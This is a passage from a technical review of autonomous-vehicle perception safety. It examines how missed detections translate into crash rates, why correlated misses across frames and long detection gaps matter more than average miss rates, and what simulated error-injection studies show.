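The result is the number of collisions per hour, and its inverse is the mean time between failures (MTBF). Both factors vary with speed and with the kind of driving, so the full model calculates the product separately for each combination and weights it by how often the combination occurs:

λ = Σ p_m Σ p_i,m Σ λ_t,m,i × p_t,m,i, summed over m, i and t

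Here m stands for a "mission profile", such as motorway driving, and i for a range of speeds. Planning errors do not appear, because the team assumes the RSS driving rules prevent them. The error rate can include hardware faults as well as misses by the trained network.

The team applied the model to German motorways using the HighD dataset, which contains 150 hours of traffic filmed by drones. They considered only misses, because brief phantom detections do little serious harm in this traffic. They counted a situation as dangerous if the vehicle ahead was braking, or if the time to collision was under five seconds assuming the following vehicle accelerated at 2 m/s².

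| Speed | Share of driving time | Vehicle ahead braking | Close behind an accelerating vehicle | Close behind a vehicle at steady speed | Dangerous in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 2.8% | 0.1% | 27.9% | 30.8% |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 2.1% | 0.3% | 15.2% | 17.6% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 2.3% | 0.4% | 8.8% | 11.5% |

The last column averages 19.9% when weighted by driving time, so about one severe miss in five would lead to a collision. (The paper gives 0.176 at one point, but that is the value for the middle speed range alone, and the paper's results follow from 0.199.) The slowest range is the most dangerous because vehicles in it are more often closing on the one ahead.

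German statistics for 2019 record 19,980 accidents with serious or fatal injuries in 252.8 billion kilometres of motorway driving, or one per 130,000 hours at an average of 100 km/h. Oboril's team puts the rate for human drivers at one severe accident per 100,000 hours and wants automated vehicles to be 10 to 100 times better. The lower target is therefore a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 10⁶ hours, or 10⁻⁶ failures per hour. Dividing that rate by 0.199 gives a maximum of 5 × 10⁻⁶ severe misses per hour, which the team rounds to a requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁵.

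The limit allows one severe miss per 200,000 hours of driving. If severe misses occur at random, a developer would need about 600,000 hours of recordings without one to be 95% confident of meeting the limit. Someone would also have to check the recordings against the true positions of the other vehicles, so testing the detector alone on ordinary public data could not demonstrate such a rate.

### Missed frames or missed objects?

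The team also ran the model in the other direction, from detector tests to a crash rate. They started from the PointPillars test described earlier, with three severe misses lasting 17 frames in 1.4 hours. No public set of motorway recordings was large enough, so they combined that test's recordings, made by the ride-hailing company Lyft, with traffic data from German motorways.

Seventeen frames in 1.4 hours is 12.1 per hour. (The paper gives the unit as "errors/second", but the calculation is only correct per hour.) Multiplying this rate by the probability of a dangerous situation gives about 2.4 collisions per hour, or one every 25 minutes.

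The figure depends on counting each missed frame as a separate error. Counting each of the three misses once instead gives one collision in 2.3 hours. The Lyft recordings have five frames a second. At ten frames a second, the same three misses would fill about 34 frames and double the calculated crash rate, even though the driving would be the same. Multiplying the rate of missed frames by the share of driving time spent in dangerous situations gives the number of missed frames in those situations, and one collision may involve dozens of missed frames.

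Oboril's team points out that one gap of 500 frames and 100 gaps of five frames both give an error rate of 0.5 in 1,000 frames, although the long gap is much more dangerous. Gap length probably explains much of the difference from Salay's result for PointPillars. The three Lyft misses lasted just over a second on average, and a tracker like Salay's, which holds an object for 0.9 s, would have bridged most of that time. The Intel and Mobileye calculation has no tracker and assumes that every missed vehicle was standing still.

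*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) includes the duration of misses. Its model, developed with members of the Intel team, has eight states, defined by whether the vehicle is driving fast or slow, whether it is at a junction or between junctions, and whether it is braking for a hazard. When the vehicle misses a hazard, the miss lasts a random time, averaging 0.8 s in fast driving between junctions. The hazard may then resolve itself, or the vehicle may detect it too late.

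If the detector misses one hazard in 1,000, the model gives a 0.1% chance of a serious accident in 9,100 hours, slightly more than a year of non-stop driving. The chance is about ten times smaller if it misses one in 10,000. A given miss rate does the most harm in fast driving between junctions, so Popov's team would improve detection there first. This ranking is more useful than the accident rates, because the team had no data on how often a late detection ends in an accident and had to try a range of values.

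Liao and colleagues convert a detection score directly into a number of collisions to estimate how many vehicles would avoid by sharing sensor data. They assume that automated driving alone halves collisions, to 5.48 a year in their setting, and use a linear regression to convert a 7.5-point rise in their safety-weighted score into a further reduction. For the spread in collisions they use √5.48, which describes how much a yearly count varies by chance, not how much collisions differ between detectors. The result also depends heavily on the starting assumption. If automated driving prevents 30% of collisions, 3.32 a year remain after sharing, and if it prevents 70%, 1.11 remain. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* more cautiously offers its scores as a way to find failures worth examining, and states that they do not replace tests of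 the complete driving system.

### When errors and danger occur together

Multiplying an average error rate by an average probability of danger is correct only if the two are unrelated. Oboril and colleagues assume they are, but darkness or fog can raise both.

Suppose a car drives in fog 10% of the time. In clear weather its detector has one severe miss per 1,000 hours, and 18% of driving time is dangerous. In fog it has ten severe misses per 1,000 hours, and 38% of driving time is dangerous.

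| | Share of driving | Severe misses per 1,000 hours | Dangerous share of time | Collisions per 1,000 hours of all driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 1 | 18% | 0.16 |
| Fog | 10% | 10 | 38% | 0.38 |
| Both, calculated separately | 100% | | | 0.54 |
| Both, from averages | 100% | 1.9 | 20% | 0.38 |

Using the averages hides 30% of the collisions, and it also hides the fact that 70% of them happen in fog.

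On motorways, this effect can make the true rate at most five times the estimate, because about a fifth of driving time is dangerous, and in the worst case every severe miss occurs during that time. Rare situations are a greater concern. If there is a stopped car in the lane for a thousandth of driving time, dependence could raise the crash rate by a factor of up to 1,000. A detector that has trouble detecting stationary vehicles but seldom misses moving ones would come close to that worst case.

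The model's definitions create a second connection between severe misses and danger. A miss is severe only if the missed vehicle is close enough to hit, so a severe miss cannot happen on an empty road. If another vehicle is that close half the time, and all the dangerous situations occur in that half, a severe miss has a 40% chance of coinciding with danger, twice the average of 20%.

Dependence can also lower the crash rate. Nearby vehicles return more laser pulses than distant ones and are usually easier to detect, so some detectors may miss fewer vehicles in the situations that matter most. As Oboril's team points out, the HighD figures describe human drivers. An automated vehicle that keeps a longer distance would be in danger less often. Developers cannot safely assume the direction of the dependence, so they have to measure it for their own vehicle.

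The full Intel and Mobileye formula can handle the fog example if engineers treat fog and clear weather as separate mission profiles, because the model then requires independence only within each profile. ISCaP's perception conditions serve the same purpose if engineers measure how common each condition is during the encounters in question. In the KITTI test, crowded scenes made up 3.5% of all scenes but 4.3% of the frames with a car ahead. This small difference could be due to chance, and the team's upper limit of 4.3% happens to cover the higher figure.

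The SOTIF standard contains a similar simplification. An example in its annex multiplies the rate of a hazardous behaviour by the probabilities that it occurs in a dangerous scenario, that nobody can prevent the accident, and that the injury is severe. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, object that the later probabilities should depend on all the earlier events, and that the example covers only one behaviour when several can lead to the same injury. They propose a sum that includes the triggering condition in every term:

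P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(H | E, B, T)

T is a triggering condition such as fog, B is the hazardous behaviour (here, failing to brake), E is the hazardous event and H is the harm. The sum runs over every known combination of T, B and E. It is an upper limit only if the list of combinations is complete, because it then includes every injury and counts some more than once when several combinations contribute to them.

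This approach needs more data, because each condition requires its own miss rate and probability of danger. When a condition has too little data, as with the 67 crowded frames, its confidence limit can dominate the whole result. Engineers with few recordings may do better to use fewer, broader conditions, as Oboril's team advises, but broader conditions capture less of the dependence.

Putze and colleagues also warn against taking the probability of a dangerous situation from general traffic data, because that probability depends on the vehicle. A car that mostly uses motorways will follow more lorries than one that avoids them. Salay's team gives the example of a vehicle that stays off busy roads because its detector performs poorly there. If a better detector allowed the vehicle to use those roads, its developers would have to recalculate the exposure as well as the miss rate.

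## Are misses in successive images independent of each other?

Misses in successive images are not independent. A detector that misses an object in one image is likely to miss it in the next, because the object, the light and the background have hardly changed. The stopped-car and No Entry sign calculations both use the binomial formula, which assumes independence. When misses cluster, long runs of misses are much more common than the formula predicts, even if the average miss rate stays the same.

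One case from the first section is enough to rule out independence. A detector missed a car driving ahead in the same lane for 38 frames. Even if it had an independent 50% chance of missing the car in each frame, it would miss all 38 only about once in 275 billion attempts.

### How long the cause of a miss lasts

If a vehicle's camera takes ten images a second, the vehicle moves 1.4 m between images at 50 km/h. A pedestrian 50 m ahead therefore appears only about 3% larger in the next image, with the same clothes and almost the same background. A network often gives similar outputs for two images this alike.

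Some causes of error pass more quickly than others. *The missing link* gives the example of a detector that misjudges the position of an oncoming car. If rain or snow causes the errors, engineers can treat them as independent, because the drops or flakes are in different places in each frame. If the car's reflective surface causes them, they recur in every frame. The same applies to misses, because image blur lasts a tenth of a second while a car's black paint stays the same for the whole approach.

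### Short gaps and long ones

The shortest gaps in detection last one image. Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors*, looked for objects that a detector missed between images in which it found them. They ran two detectors, SSD and M2Det, on 73 videos of varied scenes and found such misses in a few percent of about 8,000 images. Of these misses, 60 to 70% had an obvious outside cause, such as motion blur or another object in the way.

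A further 20 to 30% came from the detectors' use of anchor boxes, which are templates of fixed sizes and positions. The network picks the template closest to the object and adjusts it to fit. As an object grows in the image, the network switches from a smaller template to a larger one, and it can give both low scores around the switch. Hosoya and colleagues prevented most of these dropouts by changing how they handled templates near the switch during training.

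A tracker can easily bridge a gap of one image. The study's definition excludes longer gaps, so its figures do not show how common those are. The anchor problem could also last longer on the road than in these videos, because when one car follows another at a constant distance, the car ahead stays the same size in the images, and that size may fall right at a changeover between anchors.

Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, designed a tracker that allows for longer gaps in detection. Each object has a hidden state, either detectable or undetectable, and the detector cannot find the object while it is undetectable. The state changes at random between images as a Markov chain, meaning that the probability of a change depends only on the present state.

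Their example is a distant car that a lidar detector loses for three frames and then finds again. Suppose the tracker is 99.9% sure that the car exists, and the detector misses 5% of objects. If misses are independent, three in a row have a probability of 0.05³, or 0.0125%. The tracker then has a better explanation for the silence, namely that no car is there, and the probability that the car exists falls to 11%:

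0.999 × 0.000125 / (0.999 × 0.000125 + 0.001) ≈ 0.11

In the version with persistent misses, a missed car has about an even chance of being missed again in the next image, so three misses in a row have a probability of about 0.7%. After those three misses, the probability that the car exists has fallen only to 87.5%. A tracker that wrongly assumes that misses are independent can therefore drop a real car too soon, and the vehicle may stop braking for it.

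The tests support the idea less than the example does. On ten KITTI scenes with 281 vehicles, adding the hidden property raised a standard tracking score by 0.2 points for a strong lidar detector (from 86.4 to 86.6), and by 1.3 and 0.8 points for two weaker systems. Treating phantoms as persistent raised the score by 5 to 14 points. The tracker already allowed for objects hidden behind others, which may have left few gaps for the property to explain. Motro and Ghosh also assumed, rather than measured, how long misses persist.

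Both studies are from 2019 and used detectors that are now old. Newer evidence is mostly indirect. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, trained a monitor to predict, from the internal signals of the lidar detector CenterPoint, whether the detector was missing any road user in a corridor reaching 50 m ahead. CenterPoint missed at least one in 15.25% of the test frames. Given one frame with a miss and one without, the monitor picked out the frame with the miss about 69% of the time. It did as well when predicting misses 1.5 s ahead, and only slightly worse (67%) at 2.5 s.

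Whatever makes CenterPoint miss objects therefore seems to last for seconds. Yatbaz and colleagues say that persistent errors may contribute to this result. However, the detector could also be missing a different person each time, because a crowded street stays crowded for seconds. The recordings are labeled only twice a second, so they cannot show gaps shorter than half a second.

A more direct measure is the longest run of consecutive misses for each object, as a share of the time the object is present. *Following the Flow* (2026) uses this measure for small objects filmed with event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole images. The existing detectors it tested often produced short bursts of frequent detections, separated by periods with few. The binomial formula leaves out this pattern, although the study's cameras and objects differ from those in road driving.

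*Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (2026) measures how often the tracker keeps the same identity for a pedestrian throughout a gap in detections, and reports this success rate by length of gap. The test requires half a second of continuous detections before the gap, so it leaves out pedestrians whom the detector has never found.

### One invisible car in a thousand

Neither the stopped-car paper nor the No Entry sign paper calculates what a few persistently missed objects would do to its result, but their published figures are enough to work it out. Suppose PointPillars misses one stopped car in 1,000 in every frame, perhaps because of its unusual shape. Suppose it misses the other 999 independently, so that the paper's upper limit of 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter still holds for them. The limit for all cars is then:

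0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻³

This is eleven times the original limit. With a stopped car every 500 m, as in the paper, it means one crash in about 11 hours of driving instead of one in 125 hours. Yet the average miss rate in normal scenes rises only from 5.2% to 5.3%, well within the 1.5 points the team added for sampling error.

The test, with 1,479 normal frames and about 77 misses, could not have revealed the problem. Even if every frame had shown a different car, only one or two of the misses would have come from cars invisible to the detector, and nothing in a single frame distinguishes those misses from the rest.

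The resulting crashes would also be worse. A gap of 14 frames interrupts braking that has already begun, and the vehicle brakes hard once it detects the stopped car again, so the shortest dangerous gaps cause slow collisions. A vehicle that never detects the car never brakes and hits it at the full 40 km/h.

For a target of one crash per million hours, the formula that assumes independent misses allows a miss rate of 3.8% per frame. If some misses persist across frames, the target also requires that no more than one stopped car in 80 million be invisible to the detector. Reducing ordinary misses would not help meet this second requirement.

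### Signs that stay invisible

A network that always misses the same one in ten No Entry signs meets the 10% requirement per image but fails 500 times as often as the limit of 1 in 5,000 taxi operations allows. A network that always misses a much smaller share of signs also exceeds the limit. In every row of this table, the average miss rate is 10%, and only the distribution of misses among the signs differs.

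| Signs missed in every image | Miss rate for the other signs | Failures per taxi operation | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | A quarter |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.99% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | Three quarters |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.9% | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 5 times |
| 1 in 100 | 9.1% | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 50 times |
| 1 in 10 | 0% | 0.1 | 500 times |

From the third row on, the failure rate almost equals the share of invisible signs, and the confirmation rule no longer affects it. The system can tolerate about one invisible sign in 6,700.

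The failure rate can exceed the limit even if no sign is completely invisible to the system. Suppose each sign has its own miss rate, and these rates follow a beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1, with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 9.5 percentage points. The correlation between misses in two images of the same sign is then only 0.1, but the system still fails to confirm about one sign in 120, roughly 40 times the limit.

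### What the authors answer

Salay's team considers it appropriate to treat misses as independent for typical cars but not for unusual ones. Its safety-case template allows only one formula for both kinds of car, and the team lists separate formulas as a future extension.

If a detector that misses an unusual car in one frame also misses it in all the others, the chance of a hazardous gap for such cars equals the miss rate for a single frame. If 1% of stopped cars are unusual and the detector misses a tenth of them, it misses one stopped car in 1,000 in every frame, as in the example above. The harder part is deciding which cars are unusual before testing. SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images, for example, rejected a construction worker, who would not seem strange to a person.

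Pai uses the binomial formula only to set requirements. Pai wants testers to verify the finished system against all ten requirements on correlated images, and they may not use the formula for that step.

This answer works because one of the ten requirements limits failures per taxi operation. The network that always misses one sign in ten would meet seven of the requirements, including every one on the average miss rate per image. It would fail the two on confirming signs in whole taxi operations and the one on the share of misses within twelve images. The per-image tests are much easier to carry out, and a developer who ran only those would approve the network.

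### Modelling the errors instead of the detector

Engineers can simulate persistent misses without running a detector. A perception error model takes the true scene and adds errors to it (the sum W + E from the first section), which can include missing objects as well as wrong positions. The driving software receives the result as if it came from real sensors. The simulator does not have to produce realistic images, and engineers can choose how often misses occur and how long they last.

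*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) modeled misses with a two-state Markov chain. In its simulations, a vehicle approached another vehicle and followed it to a red light. The researchers could set the share of time spent in each state and the average time before a switch, which ranged up to 10 s. Changing only the average time before a switch let them compare many short gaps in detection with a few long ones at the same average miss rate.

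*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) uses an error model to estimate the probability of rare failures. The model samples each detection based on the current state of the scene, such as the vehicle's position and speed, so misses can persist across images only if their cause is part of that state. For example, a model that includes distance but not clothing cannot represent a pedestrian whose clothes make them hard to detect throughout the vehicle's approach, though it can represent distant pedestrians being harder to detect.

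Piazzoni and colleagues later developed a procedure for fitting such models to data. They applied it to Apollo, an open-source driving system, using nuScenes recordings, and compared camera, lidar and combined set-ups in a simulator.

### The chance of a long gap

A two-state chain needs only two probabilities. Let a be the probability that the detector loses an object it has just detected, and b the probability that it finds an object it has just missed. In the long run, the miss rate per frame is

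p = a / (a + b)

and the average gap lasts 1/b frames. Misses are independent only in the special case where a = p and b = 1 − p.

In the stopped-car example, 14 misses in a row can cause a collision. The probability of such a run somewhere in the 55 frames is approximately

p × (1 − b)¹³ × (1 + 41b)

The gap can start in the first frame, with probability p, or in any of the next 41, with probability pb each. It then has to continue for another 13 frames. With the miss rate fixed at the measured 5.2%, the result depends on the average length of a gap:

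| Average gap | Chance that a missed car is missed again | Chance of 14 misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 frames (independent misses) | 5.2% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 2 frames | 50% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 frames | 67% | 3.9 × 10⁻³ |
| 5 frames | 80% | 2.6 × 10⁻² |

An average gap of only two frames is enough to exceed the paper's upper limit of 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, intended as cautious. Average gap length therefore matters at least as much as the miss rate, but standard detector benchmarks do not report it.

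The chain also has a weakness, because it gives a gap the same chance b of ending in the next frame however long the gap has lasted. Even with an average gap of five frames, the chain predicts that a car will be missed in all 55 frames only once in about 3.3 million encounters. If the detector actually misses one car in 1,000 for the whole encounter, a chain fitted to the average gap will greatly underestimate that rate. Engineers can avoid this problem by letting a and b vary between objects, with b close to zero for a few of them.

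### Controllers designed to expect misses

Error models can also help engineers design the driving policy. In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed a cruise controller that follows another car at 5 m, and modeled misses with a continuous-time Markov chain. While detection works, misses begin at a rate of 0.5 per second, and each lasts 0.25 s on average, so the car ahead goes undetected 11% of the time. In a harder setting, misses begin at three per second, and the car goes undetected 43% of the time.

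The controller uses a different rule in each state. While detection works, it sets the acceleration from the distance error and the speed difference:

acceleration = −2.61 × distance error − 1.76 × speed difference

During a miss it uses only the speed difference, multiplied by −2.52. It cannot correct the distance in that state, but it can still keep the error under control overall if misses end soon enough. The team's condition for this is that a positive definite matrix P(i) exists for each state i, such that

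A(i)ᵀP(i) + P(i)A(i) + Σ q(i,j)P(j) < 0, summed over the states j

A(i) describes how the distance and speed errors change under the controller in state i, and the q(i,j) are the switching rates. The matrices P(i) define a measure of the total error. If the inequality holds, this measure shrinks on average whenever it is large, though it may grow during a miss.

The team compared its controller with a standard car-following formula, a rule-based controller and a learned one. All four coped when misses were rare and the car ahead kept a constant speed. When the car ahead went undetected 43% of the time and its speed varied, only the new controller settled at the right distance. Simulated collisions occurred in tests of the other three.

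*Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, adds a constant measurement bias and uses steps of 0.01 s. At each step, a missed car has a 70% chance of staying missed, and a detected car has a 20% chance of being lost. The car is therefore missed 40% of the time, but each run of misses lasts only 0.033 s on average. Over 200 trials, the standard formula led to several potential collisions, while the new controllers led to none.

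These gaps are too short to represent a detector that takes ten images a second. A single missed image would last ten of the model's steps, and only 4% of the simulated gaps last that long. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, braking came late after gaps of more than 0.4 s. Only about one in 1.6 million gaps from the companion paper's chain would be that long. The first paper's chain is a harder test, because about one in five of its gaps exceeds 0.4 s.

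The guarantees in both papers depend on knowing the switching probabilities in advance, and the team concedes that these may change with weather, traffic and light. The guarantees also limit the average squared error in following distance, not the probability of a collision. A rare, long gap in detection can end in a crash while adding little to that average.

The papers also define a miss as a milder failure than the rest of the safety literature does. During a miss, the controller loses the distance to the car ahead but still receives an estimate of its relative speed. The controller also switches to its second rule, which is possible only if the system already has the car on its list and registers that detections have stopped. For a pedestrian the detector has never found, the system has no speed estimate and nothing to trigger the switch.

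## What happens in simulated driving when obstacles are missed?

A driving simulator stores the true position of every object, so an experimenter can delete an object from the list before the list reaches the planner. This technique, called error injection, lets researchers test a detection gap of any length at any moment without endangering anyone. In most of these experiments, a few long gaps did more harm than many brief ones, and the same miss could be harmless or cause a crash depending on when it happened.

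### Deleting an object from the list

At each time step, the simulator passes the true list of objects to a small program, which removes an object, adds a phantom one or shifts an object's position. The planner uses the altered list to set the throttle, brakes and steering, and the simulator then moves the vehicle. The experimenter also runs the same scene without errors as a baseline.

The baseline is necessary because a car can also hit an obstacle it has detected. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) tested driving models that turn camera images directly into a path, and found that they can register an obstacle without braking for it. Adding a stationary vehicle to 24 reconstructed street scenes raised the share of runs with a frontal collision from about one in four to about four in five, an increase that anyone who saw only the crashes could easily have blamed on missed detections.

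Experimenters can also introduce errors earlier, in the sensor data. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) provides software that corrupts camera, lidar or radar data in bursts of consecutive frames. Experimenters can then feed the corrupted data to a real detector to see which faults cause misses. This requires realistic sensor data and a detector. Editing the object list requires neither and gives exact control over each gap, but the chosen gaps may not resemble those of any real detector. Piazzoni and colleagues consider an error model valid only if the vehicle behaves as it would with its real perception system. They say that properly validating a model fitted to real recordings would require physical tests.

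### A junction with one car missing

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) simulated a car crossing a one-way street at a junction without traffic lights. Five cars with right of way approach from the left at up to 54 km/h. The test car starts 250 m from the junction, predicts when the street will be clear, and adjusts its speed to arrive during a gap. The traffic runs in OpenDS, an open-source driving simulator, while the control software and error injection run in MATLAB.

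The team completed 8,695 baseline runs and 9,661 runs with error injection. They used logistic regression to estimate how each type of error changed the odds of a collision (the probability of a collision divided by the probability of no collision). The paper rounds the baseline odds to 0.01, but its other statistics imply about 0.013, or a collision in 1.3% of runs. The last column of the table uses that figure.

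| Error | Change to the object list | Odds of a collision relative to baseline (95% interval) | Implied share of runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One crossing car disappears | 5.20 (3.91–6.88) | 6.3% |
| Blind region | Every car within a sector of 40 to 60° disappears | 4.92 (3.69–6.54) | 6.0% |
| Angular drift | All cars shift sideways by 5 to 25° | 2.52 (1.94–3.27) | 3.2% |
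| Phantom | A car that does not exist appears | 2.23 (1.53–3.17) | 2.8% |
| Delay | The list arrives 0.29 or 0.58 s late | 1.81 (1.11–2.81) | 2.3% |
| Linear drift | All cars seem nearer to the junction or farther from it | 1.46 (0.68–2.74) | 1.9% |

Missed detections and blind regions each raised the odds of a collision about fivefold, and their intervals overlap too much to rank one above the other. The result for linear drift is compatible with no effect. Phantoms may be more disruptive than the table suggests, because a run in which the car waits forever for a gap counts as collision-free.

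The effect of an error depended heavily on which of the five cars it involved. When the software deleted or invented the first car, the odds of a collision were 6.09 times those with no injected error. The odds were 5.00 times as high for the second car but only 0.24 times as high for the third, so errors involving the third car were associated with fewer collisions. These figures combine misses and phantoms. Nascimento's team thinks other starting positions or speeds would change this pattern. A missing car is dangerous only if it would reach the junction at about the same time as the test car.

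The effect of a delay similarly depends on its length. A delay of 0.29 s had no significant effect on collisions, but a delay of 0.58 s tripled the odds of one.

The effect of a missed obstacle also depends on the planner. *OnCue* (2026) compared simulated encounters in which the planner either did or did not receive a hidden cyclist's position. The cyclist moved identically in both cases. Withholding the position raised the collision rate by 7.9 percentage points for one planner and 10.7 for another. A more cautious version of the second planner rarely hit the cyclist in either case.

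### Lasting errors and flickering ones

Nascimento and colleagues also compared permanent errors with intermittent ones, using probabilities of 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50%. For intermittent errors, the software decided at random in every control cycle of about 14.5 ms whether to miss a car. At 50%, the car was missed half the time, in gaps that averaged 29 ms. For permanent errors, the software decided once per run, so at 50% the car was missed throughout half the runs and detected throughout the rest.

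Both methods produce the same amount of error on average, but permanent errors raised the odds of a collision by a factor of 3.86 and intermittent errors by a factor of 2.34. The 95% intervals do not overlap. This comparison combines all six types of error rather than isolating misses, but it supports the previous section's point that an average miss rate does not show the danger of long gaps in detection.

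A tracker would probably have filled many of the intermittent gaps in detection, but the team leaves the effect of such filtering over time to future work. The intermittent errors were also much shorter than a real detector's would be, since a detector processing ten images a second leaves a gap of about seven control cycles when it misses an obstacle in a single image.

The odds for permanent errors understate the effect of an error when one occurs, because most of the "permanent" runs contain no error. At a probability of 1%, 99 runs in 100 have none, and across the five probabilities only about 18% of the runs have one. If the runs without an error crashed at the baseline rate, about one in five of the runs with a permanent error ended in a collision.

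The study's results for distance are harder to trust. The test car's smallest distance to another car averaged 8.62 m in the baseline and 6.89 m in the permanent runs. But if 82% of the permanent runs had no error and matched the baseline, the average would have been at least 7.05 m, even with a distance of zero in all the others. Something besides the injected errors must therefore have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision results seem less affected, because the odds of a collision at probabilities of 1% and 5% did not differ significantly from the baseline. The team did not count how often errors were active and recommends that future studies do so.

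### Losing the car ahead

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* tests braking more directly, by altering the output of a lidar detector in six kinds of simulated traffic, including motorway driving behind another vehicle. The test car has adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, and emergency braking that triggers when the time to collision falls below 1.2 s.

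Without injected errors, none of the 120 highway-following runs ended in a collision. When the vehicle ahead disappeared from the object list for more than 0.4 s, 27.3% of runs ended in one. These collisions happened after the vehicle had returned to the list. The controller treated it as a new object and restarted its assessment of the danger, which contributed to the average braking delay of 0.6 s mentioned in the first section.

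A delay of 0.6 s uses up half of the 1.2 s available. Suppose the car brakes at 6 m/s², the hardest braking in the baseline runs, and the vehicle ahead keeps a constant speed. Braking 1.2 s before impact then prevents a collision at closing speeds up to 52 km/h, but braking 0.6 s before impact prevents one only up to 26 km/h.

Other errors also disturbed the braking:

- Overestimating distances by 20% delayed braking by 0.5 s on average in highway traffic, almost as much as losing the vehicle ahead.
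- Phantoms triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs. In most of these cases the phantom lasted less than 0.3 s.
- Detections that came and went in successive frames made the car alternate between braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs.

The researchers reduced the collision rate after lost detections from 27.3% to 9.4% by making the car slow down whenever its detections became unstable. Travel time rose by 6.8%. They also tried allowing emergency braking only after three consecutive detections, which cut false emergency braking by 63.7%. This rule could further delay braking when a lost vehicle is detected again, since the controller treats it as new, but the researchers did not report this effect separately.

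The 27.3% figure illustrates how a controller can fail, but it is weak evidence of how often one would. The study omits the name of its simulator, the number of runs that included a lost vehicle, and the collision rates for gaps of different lengths. It also reports that the time to collision never fell below 1.6 s in the baseline runs, yet emergency braking, which has a 1.2 s threshold, triggered in 6.1% of them. Both can be true only if the controller's estimates of this time were well below the true values.

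The 0.4 s limit also does not apply generally. In the stopped-car calculation from *The missing link*, a gap in detections had to last 1.4 s before it could cause a crash, because a tracker bridged the first nine frames.

### Gap length and detection rate

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* makes the most direct comparison of gap length with detection rate. Its 2020 car-following experiments used the two-state model of misses from the previous section, and the open-source system Apollo drove the car.

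Collisions became rarer as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but further increases made no difference. The length of the longest gap in detection had a much stronger effect. If the gaps were short enough, Apollo could avoid a collision even when it received the other vehicle's position only a small part of the time.

A pedestrian crossing the road produced a different result. Apollo received the pedestrian's position in every frame, but the researchers made it lose track of the pedestrian's identity at random, with a probability varied from 0 to 100%. Each time, Apollo treated the pedestrian as a new obstacle and could not work out their speed. As the probability approached 50%, Apollo failed to predict that the pedestrian would enter its path and did not brake. Even very brief interruptions in tracking can matter for someone approaching from the side, whereas a vehicle ahead is already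 in the lane, so its position alone shows the danger.

The detection rate does not measure errors in position, which can also be dangerous. Piazzoni and colleagues ran each combination of their fitted error models and scenarios 500 times. With errors typical of a camera alone, the car came within 1 m of a jaywalking pedestrian in 99.2% of runs. This never happened with errors typical of lidar or of all the sensors together. The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the other two, but it placed the pedestrian so inaccurately that Apollo did not recognise the danger.

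When a detector finally picks up a missed obstacle matters as much as how long it missed it. In one run described in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Apollo detected a pedestrian at close range, braked, and hit them 0.5 s later. Even braking at 7 m/s² for that half second would have reduced the car's speed by only 13 km/h. By contrast, *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* describes recorded traffic in which a detector missed a car in the ego vehicle's lane for about 16 s. Both vehicles were slowing to a stop, and avoiding a collision never required braking harder than 2.4 m/s².

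### A model covering thousands of hours

The simulations above cover single encounters. The eight-state model by Popov and colleagues covers thousands of hours because it calculates the probability of an accident from the rates at which a vehicle moves between states, rather than simulating individual manoeuvres. The team estimated most of these rates from recordings of human drivers.

Four of the states represent hazards that require braking. In the experiments on perception alone, the vehicle always detects a missed hazard eventually, but perhaps too late to prevent an accident.

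| Hazard occurs during | Average length of a miss | Possible accident |
|---|---|---|
| Fast driving between junctions | 0.8 s | Serious |
| Fast driving at a junction | 1.6 s | Serious |
| Slow driving at a junction | 2.9 s | Minor |
| Slow driving between junctions | 1.6 s | Minor |

The table lists the states in the order in which Popov's team would improve detection. If the vehicle overlooks one hazard in 1,000 in all four states, the chance in 9,100 hours is 0.12% for a minor accident and 0.1% for a serious one. The model produces no minor accidents when misses are possible only in fast driving, and no serious ones when they are possible only in slow driving.

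This split follows from the model's definitions, which count any speed above 15 m/s (54 km/h) as fast and include only collisions between four-wheeled vehicles. The model therefore does not cover a pedestrian hit at 40 km/h, who could easily die.

The ranking of the two fast states probably reflects how often drivers brake in each. In the recordings, drivers went from fast driving without braking to fast driving with braking 2,870 times between junctions, but only twice within a junction. More braking gives the vehicle more chances to miss a hazard. The order could be different in a city where drivers brake more often at junctions.

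Popov's team also found that the length of a miss had almost no effect on safety. This result, too, follows from an assumption in their model, which gives a late detection the same accident rate whether the miss lasted a tenth of a second or five seconds. The model cannot represent the distance a vehicle loses while it fails to brake, so the result seems to contradict the driving simulations.

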